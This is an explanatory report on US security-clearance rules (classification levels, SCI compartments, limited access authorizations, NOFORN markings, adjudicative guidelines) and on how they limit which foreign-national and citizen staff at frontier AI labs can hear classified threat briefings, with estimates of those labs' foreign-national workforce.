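# Foreign Nationals at Frontier AI Labs and Access to Classified Threat Intelligence

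## What does a person need before an agency can brief them on a classified threat?

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Foreign governments try to steal from them, and US agencies collect intelligence about those attempts, much of it classified. With narrow exceptions, agencies may share classified intelligence only with US citizens who hold a security clearance, a government finding that a person is eligible for classified information up to a stated level. Many of the people who build and defend the models are foreign nationals (anyone who is not a US citizen, including green-card holders).

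Suppose the FBI learns that a foreign intelligence service wants to steal the weights of a lab's next model. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.) The FBI knows which hacking group has been assigned the theft and that the group plans to break in through the software that manages the lab's training runs. Ten engineers maintain that software and could fix the vulnerability in a day. Five are US citizens. Of the other five, two hold green cards, two are on temporary work visas and one works from the London office. The FBI cannot brief all ten. It probably cannot brief the five citizens either, because citizenship is only the first requirement.

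The case is invented, but the staffing is realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

### Levels and compartments

*Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), an executive order, sets the rules on classification. It defines three levels by the harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about which one applies.

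The order covers only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A lab's weights, source code and server logs ordinarily belong to the lab, so they are not classified, even if they are valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Separate rules therefore govern who may read classified information and who may work on the models. All ten engineers can keep working on the training software, regardless of what the FBI is allowed to tell them about it.

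Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a system for handling classified intelligence, though people often take it for a fourth classification level above Top Secret. Agencies use it for intelligence from particular sources, methods or analytic processes, and they divide it into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. Someone with a Top Secret clearance can't see anything in a compartment until an agency approves them for SCI and admits them to that compartment, and even then they must read the material in a specially secured room. Obama's order provides for a similar system, special access programs, when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the usual eligibility criteria would not protect it. A lab employee can therefore have a clearance at the right level and still not be allowed to receive a particular briefing.

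### Eligibility, a signature and need-to-know

A clearance alone does not give access. Under the 2009 order, a person needs a favourable finding of eligibility from an agency head or a delegate, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information. The government's briefing booklet on the nondisclosure form describes the clearance as "the first of three requirements", according to an excerpt on The Black Vault, a website that republishes government records.

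An older executive order, the Federal Register's *Access to Classified Information* (1995), sets the test for eligibility. Investigators examine the applicant's background, and trained adjudicators then decide whether it shows loyalty, honesty, sound judgement, and freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential coercion. Any doubt counts against the applicant. Those who gain access must also consent in writing to official checks of their bank records, credit reports and foreign travel while they have access and for three years afterwards.

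A lab cannot have its whole staff cleared as a precaution, because the 1995 order prohibits requests for eligibility beyond actual requirements, and agencies must keep the number of eligible people to the minimum their work needs. The order also says that no title, rank or affiliation makes anyone eligible by right. For example, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA), sits on OpenAI's board (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*), but the seat by itself does not entitle him to a briefing on threats to the company.

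The order also applies only to "employees", which it defines to include the staff of government contractors, licensees and grantees, and anyone else who acts on an agency's behalf. An engineer whose lab does no government work must fit one of these categories before an agency can start vetting them.

Signing the nondisclosure agreement is easy. The signer also receives training on how to protect the material and on the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for failing to do so. Complying becomes harder later, when the signer has to ask an uncleared colleague to rebuild a system overnight without explaining why.

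Need-to-know is a finding that someone requires specific classified information to perform, or assist in, "a lawful and authorized governmental function". The word "specific" excludes people who have a clearance but no part in the matter. A lab's finance chief who held a Top Secret clearance from an earlier career would still not be told about the training software. Defending a private company's network is not obviously a governmental function, so an agency has to reason that the engineers would be assisting its own counterintelligence or cyber-defence work. That is not hard to argue when a foreign intelligence service is behind the threat, and the wording probably stops few briefings. But the 2009 order leaves the finding to the executive branch, so a lab cannot establish its own need-to-know by pointing out that it is the victim.

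If the only clearance among the ten engineers is a Secret clearance held by one of the five citizens, and the FBI's information is Top Secret and in an SCI compartment, the bureau cannot brief any of them that afternoon through the ordinary procedure.

### Why the intelligence is secret in the first place

Even when a warning is short and dull, the agency has to protect how it learned of the threat. Obama's 2009 order lists intelligence sources and methods among the grounds for classification, along with information that a foreign government supplied in confidence. The FBI may know a hacking group's plan because the NSA reads the group's messages, because someone has access to the server it works from, or because an officer of the foreign intelligence service behind it is an informant. A precise warning narrows the possibilities. If the lab closes exactly the right hole a week before the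 attack, the foreign service will ask who knew about the plan, change its servers and perhaps arrest someone, and the agency will lose its view of the group's other targets. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, argues for sharing much more threat intelligence with AI companies but accepts that some of it may be too sensitive to share for this reason. However, the 2009 order also requires officials, whenever practicable, to confine a small classified portion to an addendum or prepare a version that can circulate at the lowest possible classification level.

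### What a threat briefing contains

A threat briefing is an agency's account to a company of who is targeting it, how, and with what aim. Classified ones are by definition out of view, but the agencies have published something close to one. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* summarises a joint advisory on distillation, which is the practice of training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.) The advisory has most of the usual parts:

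- **Actor.** The agencies name six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and judge that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity.
- **Target.** The companies went after restricted capabilities of US models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, from late 2024 at the latest.
- **Technique.** They spread their requests over the labs' own interfaces, cloud platforms and resellers, and used a grey market of proxies to get round geographic restrictions.
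- **Indicators.** These are the traces a defender can search for. Here they include anomalous accounts, odd ratios of usage to subscriptions, and query volumes on the scale of a large enterprise.

The agencies also recommend countermeasures, such as subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, which makes those answers less useful as training data.

Any engineer at any lab can read this description of distillation, whatever their nationality, so the clearance rules do not keep foreign nationals from all government threat information. But the example is a poor basis for generalising. Distillation happens through the service a lab sells to the public, and the lab's own logs hold much of the evidence, so the agencies probably revealed little by describing it. By contrast, a lab may have no trace yet of a plan to break into its internal network, and the agency may know of the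 plan only from watching the people who made it.

Recruitment is even harder to describe precisely in public. In one scenario that OpenAI has presented to its employees, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about their work during small talk. Mint reports that staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about outsiders. A classified briefing could add the recruiter's name and cover story, and the names of employees already approached.

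A briefing sometimes names a suspected insider. Constantin reports that Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that people seeking jobs under false identities have targeted it, that it expects more of them, and that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join. An agency that has a suspect's name will want very few people to hear it, perhaps the chief executive, a lawyer and the head of security. Need-to-know then excludes nearly every citizen in the company too, so the citizenship rule makes little difference to who hears the name.

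Such a case may become public only when prosecutors bring charges. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, over a recording device behind a television in a company meeting room. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have said they have no evidence that he acted for a foreign government, according to *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, Key4biz's Italian account of a New York Times investigation.

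### Who would brief a lab

Several agencies could give such a briefing, and which one does depends largely on how it learned of the threat. The FBI handles counterintelligence inside the United States, so it would most likely be the one to warn of a recruiter or a suspect employee. Its director, Kash Patel, called the protection of AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities" when he announced Alfozan's arrest. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and works with companies on such threats through its AI Security Center, is a likelier source of warnings about hackers. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency within the Department of Homeland Security, announced the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 as a forum for work with companies. The forum has since run exercises on AI incidents, and CSET suggests that it could carry more intelligence to frontier labs.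 The Energy Department already has ties to Anthropic, because its National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) requires the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to build partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI. These partnerships "may include sharing threat intelligence", but the memorandum does not require them to share it.

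The channels may not work well yet. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The more established channels also serve different companies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees contractors that handle classified material. Key4biz reports that the agency identified about 2,900 attempts by foreign parties to get sensitive information or technology in fiscal year 2025, about 7% more than the year before. That figure covers companies and universities that hold security clearances, so it excludes labs without one.

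### Citizens, residents, visa holders and staff abroad

The clearance rules depend on citizenship. Export law, which governs who may receive controlled technology, counts citizens, permanent residents, and refugees and asylees whom the law protects as "US persons", and anyone else as a "foreign person". If a lab shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), and the lab may need a licence.

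| Legal status | Foreign national? | Foreign person under export law? | Can hold a security clearance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | No | Yes, after a favourable investigation |
| Permanent resident (green card) | Yes | No | No |
| Temporary visa holder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee abroad with neither US citizenship nor a green card | Yes | Yes | No |

Living abroad, the last row, is not a legal status in the way the others are. An American in the London office is still a citizen and can hold a clearance, while a British colleague there is a foreign person. When the lab sends controlled technology to that colleague, it is literally exporting it.

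Most of the confusion is about green-card holders. The two permanent residents among the ten engineers are US persons, so the lab's export lawyers group them with the citizens and let them handle controlled technology without a licence. They cannot get clearances, though a manager who knows them as "US persons" could easily assume that they can. The 1995 Federal Register text reserves eligibility for US citizens, apart from limited access for some non-citizens with special expertise. The FBI therefore could not clear them to hear its classified warning that a foreign service wants to steal the technology they may work on every day.

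## Which employees can be cleared, and which cannot?

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. The rule comes from section 3.1(b) of Executive Order 12968, the 1995 order that also sets the test for eligibility. It requires citizenship and a completed investigation, with two exceptions. Under section 3.3 an agency can grant temporary eligibility while an investigation is still running, and under section 2.6 it can give a non-citizen limited access without a clearance. Presidents have amended the order since the Federal Register printed it, but the citizenship rule still holds. The current guidance for contractors, in DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, is that non-citizens "do not qualify for a security clearance". (DCSA is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.)

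Companies that agencies allow to see classified information must also follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). As the manual stood in July 2026, a company needs a facility clearance, which is a government finding that the company itself may have access to classified information, before it can give any employee access. The company must then check original or certified proof of each applicant's citizenship, which can be a birth certificate or a naturalisation certificate. It must also "make every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. Only citizens can receive temporary eligibility.

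The order forbids discrimination by national origin but not by citizenship, so an agency can turn down a Chinese citizen because of her citizenship. It can't turn down an American for being born in Shanghai, but it can turn him down if his parents still live there and the Chinese government could put pressure on him through them.

### How a non-citizen gets limited access

Contractors use the section 2.6 exception through a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), a narrow permission that lets a non-citizen see specified classified information, up to Secret. It is not a clearance. The process has six main steps:

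1. A government agency has a contract with the company that involves particular classified information. An LAA attaches to that contract, so an engineer cannot apply alone, and a lab without classified contracts cannot apply at all.
2. The company argues that the person has unique or unusual skills that the contract urgently needs, and that no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency has to agree.
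3. The company gets a written decision from a disclosure official that the information may go to the person's country of citizenship, or an export licence from the State Department.
4. The company sends DCSA an application that the official in charge of the programme has endorsed, with proof of citizenship and any clearance certificate from the person's own government. It also submits a technology control plan, which sets out what the person may see and how the company will keep them away from everything else. DCSA's *FAQs* give badges, escorts and separate work areas as examples.
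5. If DCSA approves the application, the company's security officer starts a background investigation. DCSA requires a Tier 5 investigation, even though the person will see nothing above Secret.
6. Access ends with the project. If the person moves to another contractor, the new employer must justify the access again. Showing them anything outside the approved scope counts as a compromise of classified information.

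Many employees at frontier labs have the unusual skills that the second step requires, but the company also has to show that no clearable citizen is available, and "clearable" includes citizens who have never applied for a clearance. If five of the ten engineers who maintain a lab's training software are citizens who know the same code, an application for one of the other five will probably fail unless that person can do something none of the citizens can.

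The order also allows an agency to approve limited access only if it can properly investigate the previous ten years of the person's life. Someone who moved from Shanghai to San Francisco six years ago spent four of those ten years in China, where American investigators can expect little help from the police or former employers. It is much easier to check someone who grew up in Toronto.

Current citizenship limits what a foreign employee may see. An engineer who has held a green card for fifteen years may still see only what the US would release to the government of her country of citizenship. A Chinese citizen may therefore see almost nothing, and certainly not what American agencies know about Chinese espionage.

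An agency head, or the senior official who runs the agency's personnel security programme, can make exceptions to all of these requirements "to further substantial national security interests". The order gives no examples of what would qualify.

### Can an LAA cover a threat briefing?

The Code of Federal Regulations lists "Intelligence information", without qualification, among the kinds of information that a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) can never cover. The FBI's warning about the planned theft of model weights is based on intelligence, so an LAA would not allow a foreign national to hear it, even if the report were only Secret and the US were willing to share it with the person's government.

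The other exclusions would stop many briefings anyway. They cover Top Secret information, two categories of nuclear data, communications security, anything another government supplied, and information whose foreign disclosure an authority has prohibited "in whole or in part". NATO information is also excluded, but citizens of NATO countries can see it for work on a specific NATO contract if their own government certifies their clearance.

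Some classified warnings may not count as intelligence. Suppose CISA examined malware from a break-in at another lab and classified its technical report as Secret. A company could argue that the report was forensic analysis rather than intelligence, and a Canadian engineer with an LAA might then be able to read it. But the LAA would have to be tied to a contract that required access to that report, and a lab that is only the next target is unlikely to have one.

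An agency can also bypass the contractor rules, because the manual does not limit its authority to grant access to anyone it designates under the executive orders and the applicable disclosure policies. Section 2.6 of the order contains no separate ban on sharing intelligence. In principle, an agency could let a foreign engineer hear a particular piece of intelligence if it had compelling reasons and the engineer had special expertise. But a lab cannot rely on this discretion, so its security plan should assume that its foreign staff will hear no classified intelligence.

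### What NOFORN and REL TO mean for one person

Agencies mark intelligence to control whether it can go abroad, and these markings also restrict who can see it inside the United States. NOFORN forbids release to foreign nationals and foreign governments. The two green-card holders among the ten engineers are foreign nationals, so they can't see a NOFORN report. A US citizen who also has a French passport is not a foreign national and can see the report with the right clearance and a need to know.

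REL TO permits release to the governments of named countries. A report marked "REL TO" Canada can go to the Canadian government, but a Canadian who writes software for a company in San Francisco does not represent that government and gains no right to read the report. The marking would help him meet one condition for an LAA, that the US is willing to release the information to his country, but LAAs exclude intelligence, and the marking does not change that.

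A lab could therefore have a Canadian head of security whose own government has read the warning while he has not.

### Citizens with foreign ties

Citizenship allows an engineer to apply. An adjudicator then decides the case under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI)'s *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4. Its thirteen guidelines cover matters from debt to drug use, and adjudicators weigh them together under the "whole-person concept", though a single serious problem can be enough for a refusal. The two that matter most for naturalised and dual citizens are Guideline B, on foreign influence, and Guideline C, on foreign preference.

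Guideline B concerns foreign ties that could divide an applicant's loyalty or expose them to pressure. An adjudicator looks at the applicant's foreign relatives, friends, colleagues, property and business interests, and asks whether any of them creates a "heightened risk" that someone could exploit or coerce the applicant. The directive also tells adjudicators to consider whether the country involved is known to target US citizens for classified or sensitive information. An engineer with a sister in Beijing will therefore have much more to explain than one with a sister in Ottawa.

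The applicant can answer these concerns in several ways. The relative's position may make it unlikely that the applicant would have to choose between the relative's interests and those of the US. The applicant's ties to the US may be so deep and longstanding that an adjudicator can expect the applicant to resolve any conflict in its favour. Contact may be too casual and infrequent to matter, though this is rarely true of parents. Having reported foreign contacts promptly also helps. Hiding one can raise a separate question of honesty under Guideline E, on personal conduct, even if the family tie itself was manageable.

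Guideline B also applies to US-born engineers, because it covers friends and professional associates as well as relatives. An engineer at a frontier lab may share an office with citizens of half a dozen countries. These contacts count against her only if they create a heightened risk, and working with a Canadian is unlikely to create one. Living with a Chinese colleague might draw more scrutiny, since the guideline also covers anyone the applicant lives with.

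Guideline C covers conduct that suggests a preference for another country. Neither dual citizenship nor the use of its rights, such as holding the other country's passport, is disqualifying without an objective sign of a conflict with US interests or an attempt at concealment. Failing to disclose a foreign passport when required raises a concern, as does using one to enter or leave the United States. An applicant can easily resolve a concern about dual citizenship if she got her second citizenship from her parents and has shown no preference for that country.

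This is more lenient than the old practice. ClearanceJobs (2017), a news site for people in cleared work, reports that until June 2017 the Defense Department and many other agencies made people surrender or destroy their foreign passports or lose their clearances. This applied even to people born in countries, such as Iran, that did not recognise dual citizenship. Another ClearanceJobs (2017) article called the revision of Guideline C the only major change after eight years of review. Foreign-born engineers who remember the old rule may wrongly assume that a second passport still rules them out.

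Agencies do not appear to publish how often they refuse naturalised or dual citizens, or how long these applicants wait, but individual rulings give some idea. Foreman (2026), an administrative judge who decides contractors' clearance cases, ruled on a man who had applied in September 2023. DCSA sent him its statement of reasons 23 months later, citing concerns about foreign preference (Guideline C) and foreign influence (Guideline B). In February 2026 the judge found no disqualifying foreign preference but denied the clearance because the man had not answered the concerns about foreign influence. The case shows that someone can satisfy Guideline C and still be denied under Guideline B after almost two and a half years, though one disputed case can't show how long an ordinary applicant waits. A lab would release several models while waiting that long to brief an engineer.

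Citizens who are denied clearance can contest the decision. The Federal Register text entitles them to written reasons, as far as national security allows, and to a lawyer at their own expense. They can also appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But an agency's decision that someone does not need access is final, so most of a lab's staff would be unable to appeal.

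An adjudicator who has concerns can also recommend approval with a warning, or with an exception and measures to manage the risk. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes that labs could adapt the clearance criteria for their own most sensitive jobs. Passing a company's checks would not give anyone a clearance.

### Extra conditions for compartmented intelligence

Much of the most useful threat intelligence is probably in SCI compartments. ODNI's thirteen guidelines also apply to SCI access, but relatives who are not US citizens cause more difficulty for SCI access than for an ordinary clearance.

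Having immediate family who were not US citizens once nearly disqualified an applicant. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Eases Clearance Restrictions on Foreign Ties* (2008) explains that an earlier directive from the Director of Central Intelligence required both applicants and their immediate families to be US citizens. A senior official could make an exception only for a "compelling need". An engineer whose parents were Chinese citizens, for example, would have needed such an exception.

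Intelligence Community Directive 704 dropped the compelling-need test in October 2008. People with close ties to non-citizens, such as foreign parents, can now get access through "a condition, deviation, or waiver from personnel security standards" (ODNI, 2008), which an official must approve. Everyone with SCI access also undergoes continuous security and counterintelligence evaluation. Officials can grant temporary access in emergencies, hostilities or exceptional circumstances, for at most a year.

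This matters for labs because the citizens with the strongest family ties to China may be among those best placed to understand a Chinese operation. The rules allow an agency to brief them, but a cautious official can easily cite those ties as a reason to choose someone else.

### Five engineers and one warning

Consider five of the ten engineers who maintain the training software. Assume their lab has a facility clearance and a classified contract, and that the FBI accepts that each of them needs to know about the planned theft.

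**The US-born engineer** has a Secret clearance, but the warning is Top Secret. Because she has already passed an investigation, Section 2.3 of the 1995 order allows an agency to give her access at a higher level for up to 180 days if an unusual operational need arises. The access is limited to specific information that the agency lists in a written record. If the intelligence belongs to the NSA, the NSA has to agree. She would still need separate approval for the SCI compartment. Her uncleared American colleagues have a slower option, which is to apply for clearances. They may receive temporary eligibility during the investigation if nothing adverse has come up.

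**The engineer naturalised from China** has lived in the United States for eighteen years. He has an American wife and two children here, and he calls his parents in Chengdu every Sunday. He can apply on the same terms as his US-born colleague, and his long history in the US counts in his favour. But his contact with his parents is close and frequent, and they live under a government that American agencies accuse of stealing AI technology. If the FBI's warning is about a Chinese intelligence service, an adjudicator will want to know what he would do if that service approached his parents. He could be approved or denied, and he should expect the decision to take time. For SCI he would also need an exception because of his parents. If he is granted access, he can read a NOFORN report on the same terms as any other American.

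**The Chinese green-card holder** can't apply for a clearance. An LAA is useless for this purpose because it would limit her to what the US is prepared to release to Beijing. Her plan to become a citizen doesn't help, because DCSA counts even "intending citizens" as foreign nationals. Naturalisation takes years and would put her in the same position as her colleague with parents in Chengdu. Until then, the FBI can give her an unclassified warning, and her manager can ask her to change the software without telling her why.

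**The Canadian on a work visa** is in a better position than she is, even though export law treats him more strictly. If the lab's contract urgently needed a skill that no available American had, he could get an LAA for Secret information that the US would release to Canada. His application could include a clearance certificate from Ottawa. He still couldn't hear the FBI's warning, because it is intelligence, which an LAA doesn't cover.

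**The British researcher in London** has a UK clearance from an earlier job with the British government, but it doesn't give her access to American secrets. Her lab can't easily get her that access, because DCSA prohibits contractors from assigning work that involves classified access to foreign nationals abroad and will not clear an overseas office to store classified material.

Governments can, however, vouch for their own citizens. To arrange a classified visit to a US facility, the British embassy would send the British employee's details and security assurances to the Defense Department. DCSA recommends that embassies do this 21 working days ahead, which is a long time if hackers are already at work. The department can sponsor the visit and set out what her hosts may disclose, leave it unsponsored, or refuse it. If it refuses, they can discuss only public information with her. It would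 probably be quicker for Washington to give the report to the British government, if it is releasable to the UK, and for British officials to brief her under their own rules. She may well have a better chance of hearing the warning than the other two foreign nationals, although she lives farthest from the lab's headquarters.

All five can read anything unclassified. The table shows what each could learn from four kinds of classified report. It assumes each has a need to know and leaves out exceptions an agency head might make.

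| Employee | Secret contract material that is not intelligence | Secret intelligence, REL TO Canada and the UK | Secret intelligence, NOFORN | SCI, NOFORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-born engineer | Yes, with a clearance | Yes, with a clearance | Yes, with a clearance | Yes, with approval for the compartment |
| Citizen naturalised from China, parents there | Yes, if he gets a clearance | Yes, if he gets a clearance | Yes, if he gets a clearance | Only with approval for the compartment and an exception for his parents |
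| Chinese green-card holder | Almost certainly not | No | No | No |
| Canadian on a work visa | Yes, with an LAA, if releasable to Canada | Only through the Canadian government | No | No |
| British researcher in London with a UK clearance | Only through the British government or on an approved visit, if releasable to the UK | Only through the British government or on an approved visit | No | No |

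## How many frontier AI staff are foreign nationals?

No frontier lab publishes a count of its staff by citizenship, and Just Security confirms that company-level figures are not public. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that immigration limits could "inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the warning gives no staff count.

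The labs could probably count the foreign nationals in their American offices quickly, because US employers have to record whether each new hire is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with temporary permission to work. Outsiders have to rely on remarks by one OpenAI executive, studies of prominent researchers, and scattered immigration records.

### Katrina Mulligan's estimates for OpenAI

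Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's director of national security partnerships, has come closest to giving a figure. According to ClearanceJobs, she told a conference run by The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that "roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons." She was looking ahead to 2026, so she probably spoke in late 2025.

Her figure covers only OpenAI's researchers, and it implies that about half or more of them were foreign nationals when she spoke. The share depends on what she meant by "U.S. persons". If she meant only citizens, it was about half. If she used the term as export law does, to include green-card holders, then half the team were on temporary visas or worked abroad, and the green-card holders were foreign nationals in addition to that half. If they made up another tenth of the team, for example, six in ten researchers could not have held a clearance.

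Mulligan returned to the subject in April 2026 at an event on Capitol Hill, where she also called for a faster route to citizenship for such workers. She estimated that "a significant number" of OpenAI's employees were not US citizens, including Chinese nationals, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). The passage gives no number for OpenAI. It also reports her saying that just half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American, but that figure covers researchers everywhere and can't be used as an estimate for OpenAI.

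### Studies of leading researchers

According to a broader figure cited by Just Security, roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The figure comes from CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, which was published in 2023 but uses data on papers from 2010 to 2021 and careers as of September 2022.

CSET listed the 100 researchers at US institutions with the most AI papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index (a score that combines the two). The lists overlapped and contained 217 people in total. The analysts searched LinkedIn profiles, CVs and other public sources for signs that each person was born, went to high school or took any degree abroad. They found such signs for 152 people, not counting ambiguous cases. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14, the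 United Kingdom with 10 and Taiwan with 9.

These researchers differ from typical lab employees. About 74% held university posts when they published the papers, and most were late in their careers or retired by 2022. The most-cited list better resembles lab staff, since 61 of its 100 members worked in industry. Of the 100, 69 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, so the foreign share does not seem to depend much on including professors.

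Age matters more. CSET thinks most of the foreign-born researchers arrived before 2010, which would have given them plenty of time to become citizens, but it makes no claim about anyone's immigration status. A 28-year-old engineer who came to the United States for a doctorate in 2021 is much less likely to have naturalised.

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, covers a younger and wider group. It is based on authors with papers at the December 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The sample was 186 papers with 867 authors, with a margin of error of 7% for the conference as a whole and somewhat more for subgroups, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. MacroPolo counts the country where an author took their undergraduate degree as their country of origin.

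Among the authors who worked at US institutions, 75% were of American or Chinese origin, up from 58% in 2019. Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition* gives the split as 38% Chinese and 37% American, so about 63% had taken their first degree outside the United States. The 2019 figure was 69%, based on the breakdown in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study that reuses MacroPolo's earlier data. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that American institutions came to rely less on foreign graduates.

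MacroPolo also found that 47% of the authors were of Chinese origin, but this figure includes people who work outside the United States, in cities such as Beijing or London. The 38% covers only people at American institutions, though some of these are universities.

A supposed update to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on a page headed "Version 3.0", is best ignored. Two of its figures also appear in Just Security, which reports that 38% of researchers at NeurIPS 2024 and other conferences took their first degrees in China, and that 72% of China-educated researchers now work in the United States. But MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish nothing new on its site, and the page's figures conflict with its earlier work. Version 3.0 has the share of China-educated researchers who work in China falling from 16% in 2019 to 11%, while the original data put it at 37%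 in 2019, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Version 3.0 also gives the share of elite researchers employed by US institutions as 59%, which was the original's figure for 2019 and had fallen to 42% by 2022.

MacroPolo's tracker recorded where researchers had studied and worked, not their citizenship. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the core technology team for Sora, OpenAI's video model. He was born and raised in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but he took his first degree at Berkeley, so MacroPolo's method would count him as American. MacroPolo nevertheless describes 42% of top researchers in 2022 as "foreign nationals" working in another country.

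When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). However, these were star recruits, and some may already have been US citizens.

### How many stay

Sheehan and Zhuang examined whether Chinese researchers were leaving the United States as relations with China worsened. They followed up on the 100 authors in MacroPolo's sample of 675 from NeurIPS 2019 who had taken their first degrees in China and worked or studied at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdocs.

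CSET also found that about 87% of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers it studied still had a US affiliation in September 2022. That group was older and came from many countries, so the two studies support each other, although the identical figure is a coincidence.

High stay rates mean that labs can expect to keep most of these people for years, but staying does not make anyone eligible for a security clearance. Neither study recorded how many of those who stayed had become citizens. The share probably varies by country of birth, because the wait for a green card does. CSET reports a wait of about four years for Chinese professionals in one common category, while Indians whose applications came up for review in November 2022 had waited at least eleven. An Indian engineer may therefore still be a foreign national long after a British colleague who arrived in the same year has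 become a citizen.

### Visa and green-card filings

Immigration filings name the employer, so they seem to offer a way to estimate the number of foreign nationals at each lab. Hindustan Times, citing Newsweek, reports that the government approved 219 beneficiaries at Anthropic for the H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026.

Anthropic's foreign workforce could be smaller or larger than that number. Some of the 219 may have left the company or become permanent residents or citizens. The count excludes green-card holders, recent graduates working on student visas, people on O-1 visas (for "extraordinary ability") and everyone in offices abroad. A lab that recruits famous researchers may use the O-1 heavily, so a low H-1B count does not necessarily mean a mostly American staff.

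Filings for permanent labour certification (PERM) are even less useful. An employer files one when it sponsors a worker for a green card, and must show that no qualified US worker is available. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had discouraged Americans from applying for such jobs. The investigation covered fewer than ten positions, according to Hindustan Times' *US claims OpenAI favored temporary visa holders over American workers*, but that is not a count of all the employees OpenAI has sponsored.

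### Foreign-born, foreign-educated, non-citizen and unclearable

News reports and policy papers often move between these four descriptions as if they were the same. Five imaginary engineers show how they come apart:

| Engineer | Foreign-born? | First degree abroad? | Foreign national? | Can hold a clearance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Nanjing, studied at Berkeley, now a US citizen | Yes | No | No | Depends on the investigation |
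| Born in Toronto, grew up in Seattle, has a green card and a Stanford degree | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Born in Ohio, US citizen, studied at Edinburgh | No | Yes | No | Depends on the investigation |
| Born and educated in Mumbai, on a work visa | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Born and educated in Texas, US citizen with large unexplained debts | No | No | No | Depends on the investigation |

Three of the five are foreign-born. Two have foreign degrees and two are foreign nationals, but these are not the same two people. The two foreign nationals cannot hold a clearance, and an adjudicator could turn down any of the three citizens, so the number without access could be anywhere from two to five.

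The foreign-born share of a workforce will nearly always be larger than the non-citizen share, because some immigrants naturalise. The unclearable share is at least as large as the non-citizen share, since it also includes citizens who would fail the investigation. The foreign-educated share could be larger or smaller than any of these. CSET's 70% includes any researcher who was foreign-born or foreign-educated. Converting it into the share barred from classified briefings would require knowing how many of the 152 have become citizens.

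Looser phrases are even more ambiguous. In court papers, the Pentagon complained about Anthropic staff with ties to China, which could mean a Chinese citizen on a visa or an American with a relative in Shanghai.

### Do security teams differ from research teams?

Security and infrastructure staff need threat intelligence most, but there appear to be no published data on their citizenship at any frontier lab. Mulligan spoke about researchers, and the academic studies count people who write papers, which security engineers rarely need to do.

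Job advertisements give some indication of staff citizenship, because only US citizens can meet the clearance requirements that some of them list. OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead* lists a TS/SCI clearance (Top Secret with access to compartmented intelligence) as helpful for candidates. For its *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* role, OpenAI seeks the same clearance plus a polygraph. Its *Personnel Security Specialist* advertisement describes an industrial security team that manages clearances for staff on classified programmes.

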